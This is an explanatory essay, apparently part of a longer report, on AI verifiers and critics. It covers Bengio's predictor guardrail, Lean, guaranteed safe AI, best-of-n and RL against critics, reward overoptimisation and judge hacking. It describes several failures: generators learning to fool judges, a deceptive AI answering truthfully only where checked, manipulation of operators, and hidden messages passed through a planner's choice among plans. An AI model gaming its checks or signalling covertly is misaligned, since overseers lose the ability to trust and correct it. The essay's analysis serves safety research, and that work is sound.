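The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that both numbers are small. The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk. In a toy case where a harmful plan needs 30 underestimates and a haphazard predictor makes each one independently with probability one half, the chance of all 30 is about one in a billion. If training multiplied that chance by at most 1,000, the bound would be about one in a million.

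Real mistakes often share a cause, though. A predictor that underrates every risk involving software could make all 30 mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues count accidental patterns of this kind in $C$, and argue that $C$ should stay small because nothing in training rewards harm. This gives a reason to expect a small $C$ but doesn't measure it. They exclude misuse by people, harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, so the loop objection remains unanswered. They also specify what the claim-labeling step must achieve, but don't supply a finished algorithm for it.

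The 2025 paper acknowledges that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, or that system may find a way round it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone who had such a guardrail would use the untrusted system at all. Bengio answers that other people may build agents anyway, and someone will then need a way to check them. In a modest example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch and the predictor estimates its benefits, harms and uncertainties before anyone installs it. The paper proposes combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

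All of this is still some way from use. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and the system was still being built in November 2026.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker, the standard example of a sound verifier, needs little of the skill it takes to find a proof. If a proof has already established "A" and "A implies B", for instance, the rules allow "B" as the next line. The checker doesn't have to work out which line would be useful, which is most of what makes mathematics hard. In Lean, a widely used language for writing such proofs, a small core program does the final check, including on proofs found by Lean's own search tools.

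The loop objection is weaker against a proof checker. A few lines of code could turn a good predictor into a planner, but a proof checker in a loop is useless without a system that is already good at finding proofs, perhaps one trained on the checker's own verdicts. In principle, a program could eventually find a proof of any provable statement by feeding the checker every possible text in order of length, but an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about $10^{170}$ texts of just 100 symbols.

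OpenAI used this arrangement on an unusually large scale in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

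Many of the results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain errors, and corrections began within a day. The company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits experts.

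By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. If each family has one main result, that leaves about 215 for people to check by reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the proofs Lean hasn't checked will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

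A proof checker would catch a sign error, because a later line would no longer follow. But the 14 revisions dealt with problems in statements, hypotheses and citations as well as in proofs, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Lean would accept a valid proof from the wrong hypotheses, so mathematicians still have to check the hypotheses themselves.

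Somebody also has to write the Lean version. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and then 17 hours on formalisation and verification. The checker itself is separate, but turning an argument into code it can check is generation, and takes a good deal of work.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a group that included Bengio and the mathematician David Dalrymple proposed using formal proofs to control what AI systems do outside mathematics. They called the approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

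- a world model, which describes the relevant part of the world mathematically, including what is uncertain about it;
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen;
- a verifier, which checks whether a proposed action meets the specification according to the model.

In the strictest version, an AI system must submit its plan for operating the city's pumps and gates with a proof that the plan is safe. A gatekeeper program checks the proof and passes on the plan only if the proof is valid. Some supporters of open agencies favour this approach as a reply to Soares. They accept that one part of the agency will hold most of the general intelligence, and would constrain that part with formal specifications.

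The critics mainly object that the proof is only about the model. If the model leaves out driftwood that can jam the gate, or the specification leaves out the substation, a plan with a valid proof can still flood the district. For some dangers, they doubt that anyone can write an adequate model. A capable AI might manipulate its operators, for example, and nobody knows how to describe human psychology as rigorously as a proof requires. Similarly, when screening orders for synthetic DNA, predicting how dangerous a virus is might require simulating an entire human body, they argue.

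Defenders reply that a model has to be true but needn't be exact. "The river will stay below five metres" can be correct even if nobody can predict the level to the centimetre, and it may be all the proof needs. For DNA, they would check only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate the body. But such a screen would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

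They also have a fallback for a faulty model. While the advanced system runs the pumps, a monitor compares the river with the model's predictions, and a simple, well-understood controller takes over if the two diverge. The verifier then only has to show that the simple controller could still recover after the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving that a whole winter of operation will be safe. Critics respond that a real guarantee would make the monitor unnecessary. This seems a fair objection to the name, and at least one researcher working on the approach agrees that "guaranteed" oversells what would be one imperfect layer of protection among several. It is a weaker objection to the engineering, because when a proof's assumptions are written down, the monitor can check whether they still hold.

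Even a sound verifier leaves the planner some freedom. If many plans pass, a system with its own aims could send a hidden message through its choice among them. A choice among 1,024 acceptable plans can carry ten bits. Defenders suggest requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Open-ended work rarely has a unique solution, so for that work they would settle for a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

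The verifier in this scheme is as separate from the planner as the proof checker Lean is from a mathematician. The world model and the specification are less separate, because the scheme's defenders expect to need AI help to write them quickly enough. People would have to review both documents for omissions without help from a proof checker.

Defenders recommend the approach only for areas that science already describes well, such as power grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots. The city's pumps and gates would probably qualify, but the decision about which districts to protect would not.

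## The view that a better checker produces a better generator

Suppose the designs for separation work as promised, so that different companies build the city's planner and critic, and the two models share no weights or training data. The critic's verdicts can still influence the plans the city gets. The city can ask for fifty drafts and keep the one the critic rates highest. The planner's developer can train the planner to write plans the critic will rate highly. Or the city can give the planner the critic's criticisms and ask it to try again.

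These three routes (selection, reward and revision) are the basis of the objection that a better checker soon makes a better generator. The objection doesn't depend on whether judging and producing use the same mechanisms inside one model. It also implies that a checker that protects people will probably help generators too, because protecting people and improving a generator both require telling good work from bad.

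### Selection

Take a generator that answers a certain kind of problem correctly 5% of the time, and a perfect checker. If a developer draws 50 answers, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

The checker will find it, so the pair succeeds 92% of the time although nobody has touched the generator.

Most checkers make mistakes. Let $p$ be the chance that a single answer is right, $a$ the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The developer keeps drawing until the checker accepts something. The odds that the accepted answer is right are then

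$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

With $p=0.05$, the odds start at 1 to 19. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 90, to about 4.7 to 1, so an accepted answer is right 83% of the time. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers instead, it multiplies the odds by only 9, and an accepted answer is right 32% of the time. Drawing more samples makes the checker more likely to accept something, but doesn't make the accepted answer more reliable, because the number of samples doesn't appear in the formula.

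| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right | Average draws until it accepts one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 7 |
| 1% | 83% | 18 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 22 |
| None | 100% | 22 |

A city that only wants to know whether to trust one finished plan cares about the same ratio, $a/b$. Cutting false acceptances from 10% to 1% makes the checker's approval ten times stronger as evidence that the plan is good. The same change raises the success rate of a developer who selects with that checker from 32% to 83%. Selection needs no training and very little code, so the developer can benefit as soon as the city does.

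Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They used each task's ordinary tests as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests to find out whether the accepted programs worked. One task asked for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests because they contained no decimals.

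The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the hidden tests. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model, even with unlimited attempts. The formula predicts at least part of this, because a generator with a low $p$ submits more wrong answers for every right one. If a stronger model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, the generator in the example can't match it as long as its checker limits it to 83%. The models in the study are now old, but the ceiling doesn't depend on their age.

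Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs became less reliable as the number of attempts grew. The formula doesn't predict this decline because it describes problems of a single difficulty, while real tasks vary. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with $p=50\%$, and half are hard, with $p=0.5\%$, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, nearly all the accepted answers are to easy tasks, and 97% of them are right. With unlimited attempts, the checker eventually accepts an answer to every hard task too. Most of those answers are wrong, so the share of all accepted answers that are right drops to 65%.

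When a faulty program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a working one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the reported comparison, even if computing was free. When the assumed harm was high enough, the best number was zero.

So a fallible checker can't turn a poor generator into an excellent one by selection alone, which limits the objection. Selection also needs right answers to choose from. If $p$ is one in a million, even a perfect checker will find a right answer in only about one of every 20,000 batches of 50 samples. But within those limits, the checker's mistakes set the ceiling, and reducing them raises it for every generator paired with that checker. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that building more accurate verifiers deserves to be a specialised field.

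### Reward

With selection, a developer has to pay for the extra drafts every time someone asks a question. Reinforcement learning limits the extra expense to training, and the generator then keeps whatever it has gained, even without the checker.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this with mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which programs like Lean can't check directly. They worked in four steps:

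1. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of the proofs as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or gaps) or 1 (complete).
2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the grade. It earned $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its grade and $s$ the mathematicians' grade.
3. A verifier could earn full marks by predicting the right grade and inventing the faults. They therefore trained another model to assess whether the listed faults were real and justified the grade, and made its assessment part of the verifier's reward. By that model's own ratings, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades.
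4. They trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would grade highly.

The generator also had to assess its own proof. Its reward was 0.76 times the grade of the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the accuracy of the self-assessment. If it wrote a worthless proof and described the faults correctly, it earned 0.24, but if it called the same proof perfect, it earned nothing. The researchers added the self-assessment because a generator asked to write and assess a proof together tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

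The trained verifier was fallible but evidently good enough to train against. Mathematicians, rather than the verifier, graded the final system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

It is harder to say how much of that came from the reward, because the contest runs also used selection and revision. The system began with 64 proofs of each problem and produced 64 analyses of each proof. It then used the criticisms to rewrite the highest-scoring proofs, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. The generator and verifier were also not fully separate, since the generator's training started from the verifier's weights and one final model did both jobs in the contests.

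The generator also helped improve the verifier. As the generator got better, it wrote proofs whose errors the verifier sometimes missed, and Shao and colleagues used these proofs to train the verifier. By the last two rounds of training, they no longer needed people to grade the new proofs. They ran the verifier many times on each proof, had other runs confirm the faults it reported, and used the result as the grade. A developer who did not use the verifier to improve the generator would also have lost this source of training data for the verifier.

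Proofs at least have a fact of the matter. For free-form writing it is often impossible to list everything a good answer must do, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, offer a way round this. An answer meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

$$\prod_{c}R(c)=\min_{c}R(c),$$

where $R(c)$ is 1 if the answer meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. So they trained a critic to guess the requirement that an answer would fail. When the generator writes a short biography of Michael Jackson, for example, the critic picks out one claim as probably false, and an external program checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets the point, and if it is true, the generator does. Both models train on the results.

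The experiment used 120 people's biographies for training and another 50 for testing. With eight-sentence biographies and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the adversarial method raised the share of correct claims from 65% to 89%. False claims per biography fell from about 12 to 3 while true ones rose slightly, so the improvement didn't come only from making fewer claims. A rival method that checked every claim reached 87% but needed 5.7 times as many checks, and training against a general-purpose reward model reached only 72%. In programming, the adversarial method used only 9% of the training data and achieved better average scores than two earlier methods.

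The critic in this experiment indicates where to look, and Wikipedia supplies the answer. No reference work could supply the answer to which districts the council should protect. The biography scores also measure only accuracy. They are good evidence that critics help generators with free-form writing whose parts can be looked up, but much weaker evidence about writing in general. Wu and colleagues also found that a critic that kept training alongside the generator worked better than a fixed one, as one would expect if generators can learn to fool a fixed critic.

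### Revision

Revision offers the cleanest test of the objection, because a researcher can freeze the generator completely and change only the critic. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, did so with mathematics problems. Their generator answers a problem, a separate critic comments on the answer, and the generator answers again. They trained the critic in alternating stages. In the judging stage it earned a reward for correctly saying whether the first answer was right. In the advice stage it also earned one when the second answer was right. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a still smaller model, on a standard set of contest problems:

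| Critic | First answers it judged correctly | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt only) | n/a | 36.9% |
| Trained only on example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| After the first judging stage | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| After the first advice stage | 82.8% | 48.6% |
| After the second judging stage | 85.0% | 49.5% |
| After the second advice stage | 86.5% | 51.0% |

Part of the jump from 36.9% to 44.2% may come simply from having a second attempt. The rows below that are comparable with one another, and they show a frozen generator doing better each time its critic improves, as the objection predicts.

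The stages contributed unequally, though. The first judging stage improved the critic's judgement by 12 points and the final answers by less than 2. The later advice stage improved its judgement by 4 points and the answers by nearly 3. Through this route, a critic that mainly gets better at spotting bad answers helps the generator less than one that gets better at explaining how to fix them. This offers at most some reassurance to anyone trying to advance checking without advancing generation, because selection and reward require only plain verdicts. A poor critic can also do harm. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the critic trained only on example critiques lowered the generator's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%.

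The critic needn't be as capable as the generator. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, paired a model of 14 billion weights with a critic of 3.8 billion. On an instruction-following test, the larger model's success rate rose from 62% to 72% when it revised its answers after reading the critic's comments. On hard science questions it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With another pair of models and 60 contest problems, a critic that could solve 40% by itself raised the generator's score from 72% to 75%, or two more problems. The baseline answers were not revised, so some of these gains may come from revision itself rather than the comments.

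Jin and colleagues then moved the benefit into the larger model's weights by a method called distillation:

1. The larger model answers a question, the small one comments, and the larger one revises.
2. The researchers keep the comment if the revised answer is correct and the comment was relevant and useful.
3. They go back through the original answer and record the probabilities that the larger model assigns to each token when it can see the comment.
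4. They train the same model to assign those probabilities when it can't see the comment.

The larger model thus learns to write as it would with the critic's help. Its score on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Distillation on science questions was less stable. The score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% partway through training, then fell to 39.3%, on a test of just 121 questions. The second step also requires an answer key to identify which revised answers are correct, and therefore which of the weak critic's hints to learn from, and no key would be available for a problem nobody can mark.

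In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026), Kim, Khalifa and colleagues tested whether critics can improve a generator's creative writing and research reports without an answer key or an encyclopedia. They rewarded a critic when its comment identified a real weakness, the generator followed the comment, and that aspect of the text got better. A large language model judged all three conditions. They then trained the generator to prefer its revised texts to its first drafts, and repeated the process with the improved generator.

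On a writing test scored out of 100, the writer's score rose from 72.3 to 76.0 with a critic trained once, and to 76.7 when the critic and the writer took turns training. A language model also did this scoring, so the writer may have only learned to produce text that language models score highly. The researchers therefore had three university students compare texts for 50 of the writing prompts without knowing which system had written them. The sample was small, but the students preferred the writer trained with the critic to the original by a wide margin, 42 to 3 with 5 ties. They also preferred the writer whose critic had trained alongside it to the one whose critic had trained once, by 36 to 5.

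They also tested what the comments themselves contributed, by having the writer revise the same first drafts with and without them before the writer itself had any training. The average score rose by 0.97 points with no comment, 0.55 with a comment intended for a different text, and 2.78 with the right comment. About a third of the gain with the right comment would have come from a second draft anyway, and the rest seems to depend on what the critic wrote about that particular text.

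Another result from this study weakens the objection. When Kim and colleagues replaced a small untrained critic with a larger one, the comments looked better to a judge, but the revised text hardly improved on average. A larger writer made much better use of the same comments. So a better checker doesn't automatically produce a better generator, and the critic may need to suit the writer. A further result strengthens the objection, because critics carried over quite well from one writer to another. A critic trained to help a much smaller model from a different company still gave the original writer 2.3 of the 3.6 points it gained from its own critic. A company that publishes a critic for its own model could easily help its competitors' models too.

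### Wei's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives this objection its most general form in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes many trials, but anyone can quickly confirm a solution. A team of engineers might need years to write the code behind Instagram, but an ordinary user can soon tell whether the site works. According to *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese-language summary by NOTA6 (2026), the law Wei draws from such cases is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

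By "easy to verify", according to NOTA6, Wei means five things:

- the task has objectively right and wrong answers;
- one check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the results track real quality closely;
- the checker can say how good an answer is, so that it can rank several.

Wei's law is a rule of thumb, and its word "proportional" can't be taken literally because verifiability has no agreed unit. The law is about tasks, while the checking-first programme is about building tools, but the two are connected because people can build tools that make a task easier to verify. Wei's examples, as summarised in NOTA6, are an answer key for a set of contest problems and thorough tests for a program.

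A panel of engineers who take a month to review each design for the flood plan is a good safeguard, but it is too slow to be useful for training an AI and can handle only one or two designs at a time. An AI critic that matched the panel's judgement would be fast, could run in thousands of copies, and would produce a score, so it would meet three of the five conditions. It would meet a fourth because matching the panel means tracking quality closely. The remaining condition is that the task has objectively right answers, and the writing experiments suggest that developers can make some progress without them. If Wei is roughly right, replacing slow human review with good AI review would make it much easier for AI to learn the task.

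Several of the proposals for improving AI's ability to check could also improve its ability to generate. Developers could use benchmarks for policy analysis, experts' grades of AI systems' work and automatically generated forecasting questions to train planners as well as checkers.

### Do the gains fall where people can check?

One could accept that a better checker produces a better generator and still doubt that this is a problem. On this view, AI becomes dangerous when it produces work that nobody can assess, but a checker improves a generator on the kind of work that the checker can assess, so people can always tell what the generator is doing. For example, a mathematician has less reason to worry about AI-written proofs if the AI's developer also releases a verifier that can find mistakes in them.

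This is a good reply where the checker is sound, since a developer who selects with a proof checker only gets more valid proofs. None of the experiments above shows that training on checkable work makes a generator dangerously better at work that nobody can check. Xi and colleagues found that their critics helped on problem sets outside the critics' training data, but those were also mathematics problems with known answers.

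The first of the reply's two weaknesses is that a checkable task can still be harmful. A program for breaking into other people's computers either gets in or doesn't, and few tasks fit Wei's five conditions better than writing one. Selection and reward would work very well on this task, but the checker would confirm only that the attack succeeds.

Its second weakness is that fallible checkers also improve generators at work that people can't check reliably. In the writing experiment, the generator improved at creative writing, where the only judges were a language model and a few students. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a method like theirs could make undesirable texts more fluent and persuasive. The selection arithmetic shows a similar problem. When a developer selects answers with the 83% checker, the 17% that are wrong are ones the checker has already accepted. If the city then runs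 the same checker on one of them, it will probably accept it again, so its approval gives the city no new information.

### Withholding a checker from training

A second reply, which follows from that problem, is that a developer can keep one checker in reserve, never use it for training or selection, and run it only on finished work. Suppose this second checker also accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's. An answer that passes both has about a 99.8% chance of being right (odds of about 426 to 1). If the first checker checked the same answer twice, the chance would still be 83%.

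A competitor who trains on both checkers may well sell a better generator than a developer who holds back the best one. The developer should lose less than the full value of a checker, however, because it can still train on an ordinary one. In the writing experiment, training with comments from a large, untrained critic raised the writer's score from 72.3 to 75.4, and training with the specialised critic raised it to 76.0, so a developer who withheld the specialised critic would have given up 0.6 points. In the mathematics experiment, the difference between the ordinary critic and the best one was nearly 7 points, which a company would find much harder to give up.

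The reserve may also not stay independent. Two critics built from the same base model may both overlook the substation, in which case the odds of 426 to 1 do not hold. The developer can also train against the reserve by accident. If a company trains twenty versions of a planner and releases the one that the reserve checker scores highest, it has used that checker for selection, even if it never used the scores as a reward. This puts far less optimization pressure on the checker than reinforcement learning over millions of outputs would, but the company would still have to limit how often anyone looks at the checker's results.

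Giving customers a checker raises a harder problem, because withholding it from training closes only one of the three routes. If the city rejects a flood plan on the critic's advice, it will ask for other plans until one passes, which is selection, or pass the criticism on to the planner, which is revision. Acting on a checker's verdicts improves the plans people end up with, and that is the reason for having a checker. Withholding the checker from training can still prevent improvements to the generator's weights, which would remain when someone used the generator without a checker.

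Withholding a checker from training can keep it from improving a generator only as long as the developer controls the checker. Once a critic is public, anyone with a generator can train against it. Even if developers can only query the critic through a paid service, a competitor could collect enough of its verdicts to train a copy. Withholding therefore seems most practical for things that are easy to keep private and expensive to recreate, such as a collection of expert marks, or unpublished forecasting questions with known outcomes. An auditor could hold these and use them to test a planner before its release, giving the developer only a final score to train on.

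## The view that better checkers would give little protection

Even if an auditor keeps a good checker in reserve and no developer ever trains against it, there are four separate reasons to doubt that the checker would protect anyone. Generators learn to get past checkers. On many important questions, nobody can tell whether a checker is right. People often don't act on warnings, even correct ones. Some kinds of checking, such as searching software for flaws, help attackers as well as defenders.

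### Generators that learn to pass

A planner trained for long enough against the city's critic will write plans that the critic rates highly, but the plans may not be better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such ratings diverge from true quality. Having people grade every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the large model's comparisons of 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

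The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell while the proxy score was still climbing. Researchers call this overoptimisation. To describe it with a formula, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and its square root:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

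Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation. For best-of-n, KL is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which grows slowly with n. If $R$ is the gain in gold score over the original model, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In the best-of-n curve, $\alpha$ is the rate at which quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the city does best by choosing among about 150 drafts. If it chose among 24 million, the chosen draft would be no better on average than one picked at random. The RL curve also peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after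 seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In the example, halving $\beta$ doubles the height of the peak and moves it to 24 million drafts, so better checkers help a lot, although they only postpone the decline.

Part of the shortfall is luck. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, the top-scoring draft has usually benefited from the noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed and vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. But this effect alone would never make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to drift, in which optimisation pushes the generator towards answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.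 The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their proxies deliberately, but Gao and colleagues expected that a capable enough model might, and they warned that their curves might then no longer hold.

### What newer experiments add

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL curve to methods that train a model on people's preferences without building a separate reward model. The curve held up, though it wasn't made for these methods.

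Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation a checker can withstand if it learns from more data. In their mathematical model, the true gain obeys

$$R\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the checker's training data, $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality. Optimising beyond the point where KL equals the logarithm can't raise this ceiling any further, and the ceiling itself rises very slowly with more data. With $p=1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by less than 40%.

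Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest checker, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse. Adding random noise that reversed about a third of the labels left the pattern much the same. This may help to explain the claim in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) that training is robust to erroneous rewards, since a generator can learn to exploit recurring errors but not random ones.

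Language models acting as judges make plenty of errors that recur. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using other language models' verdicts as the reward. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for the smaller generator, with 0.5 billion weights, against three judges from one family:

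| Size of judge (weights) | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Generator's true accuracy, before → after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Across 12 pairings of generator and judge, Wang found no detectable gain in accuracy on new problems, so the initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curve is missing. The judges may not be the reason for the generator in the table, since rewarding it for correct answers didn't detectably help either. But the larger generator gained about five percentage points when the reward came from an answer key.

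In one answer that the best judge accepted, the generator correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A better judge accepted fewer such answers, but size alone didn't make a judge good. Two other judges from different families, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended up accepting 89% and 76% of wrong answers.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a remedy for some tasks. A model trained on its own verdicts raised its pass rate from 72% to 94% while its true accuracy stayed near 20%. Telling the judge to recompute the solution hardly helped, and the judge still accepted 72% of a set of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake.

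But the judge has to be able to solve the problem, and the problem has to have a single answer to compare, which flood planning doesn't because two good plans can differ. Zhou also deliberately kept the generator from writing out its reasoning, which made it much less accurate. When the generator could reason step by step, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

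### Does a partial check still help?

A checker that catches some errors is usually better than none if nobody has trained the generator against it. Suppose a third of answers are right and the checker accepts 80% of those. If it also accepts 16% of wrong answers, as Wang's best judge did at first, an accepted answer is right 71% of the time. If training raises that 16% to 47% and nothing else changes, the figure drops to 46%, which is still better than the one third that would be right without a checker. The weakest judge in the table, however, ended up accepting nearly everything from a generator that had become much worse.

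A developer could also stop training before quality starts to fall, but to find that point it needs a measure of quality that it trusts more than the checker. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that the safe amount of KL varies with model size, so a fixed limit on KL isn't a reliable substitute.

Adding more checkers helps less when they fail on the same cases, as language models tend to do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which suggests using checkers from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) casts doubt on that advice, because it found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from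 the same one. Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions, and found that they erred in the same places and that combining them gained little.

Zhou's results show how much this matters for a panel of three judges from different families that accepts an answer only if all three do. Before training, the judges individually accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 24%, but it accepted 44%. In the mildest of three training runs, that rose to 55%. Independent errors would have lowered it only to 47%, because by then most of the problem was that each judge had become easy to fool.

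The reply about independence is stronger when the second check uses different evidence. A surveyor who visits the substation doesn't have to judge the plan by how convincing it sounds. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that a model evaluating itself needs evidence independent of both the model that acts and the model that judges. Tests, measurements and answer keys can supply this evidence where they exist.

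### Misdirection that nobody detects

Forethought worries about cases where no such evidence exists. It expects most tools to become fairly useful just by relying on the underlying model's general good sense, but sees a risk when developers try to make them excellent. If training rewards whatever people find helpful, a tool for philosophical or conceptual research could learn to produce explanations that satisfy people without being true. People might then use it to decide, for example, whether digital minds are conscious, and mistakenly give enormous power to minds that aren't or mistreat minds that are.

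Human judgement can guide the development of such a tool, but it becomes relatively expensive as AI takes over the rest of the work. Developers may be tempted to have AI systems judge the tool instead, but then somebody has to judge those systems. Forethought asks how to ensure that subtle errors in the first judges shrink with each round instead of compounding.

A toy model makes the regress clearer. Suppose each judge passes on a fraction $r$ of its error to the judge it trains, and each round of training adds a new error $s$:

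$$e_{k+1}=r\,e_k+s.$$

If $r=0.5$ and $s$ is one percentage point, the error settles at two points, however bad the first judge was. If $r=1.2$, an initial error of one point grows to more than six after ten rounds, even with no new errors. The regress could therefore be harmless or disastrous depending on $r$, which nobody can measure without ground truth. Zhou could tell that the model's verdicts had diverged from the truth only by keeping an answer key hidden from the judge.

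One reply is that people can test a tool on questions whose answers they know, then trust it on similar questions whose answers they don't. Forethought thinks forecasting mostly avoids the problem for this reason, except for forecasts about the distant future. The reply is reasonable for honest mistakes, which are likely to show up on both kinds of question. It is much weaker against a deceptive AI system, which could answer truthfully whenever people can check.

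People thinking without AI also lack ground truth on these questions, so a tool should be judged against the mistakes they would make anyway. A tool could be somewhat biased and still do better. But if millions of people rely on one tool, they will share its bias, whereas people who think for themselves at least make different mistakes. Forethought says it has no clear picture of a solution and wants both theoretical work and studies of how current tools fail.

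### Warnings that change nothing

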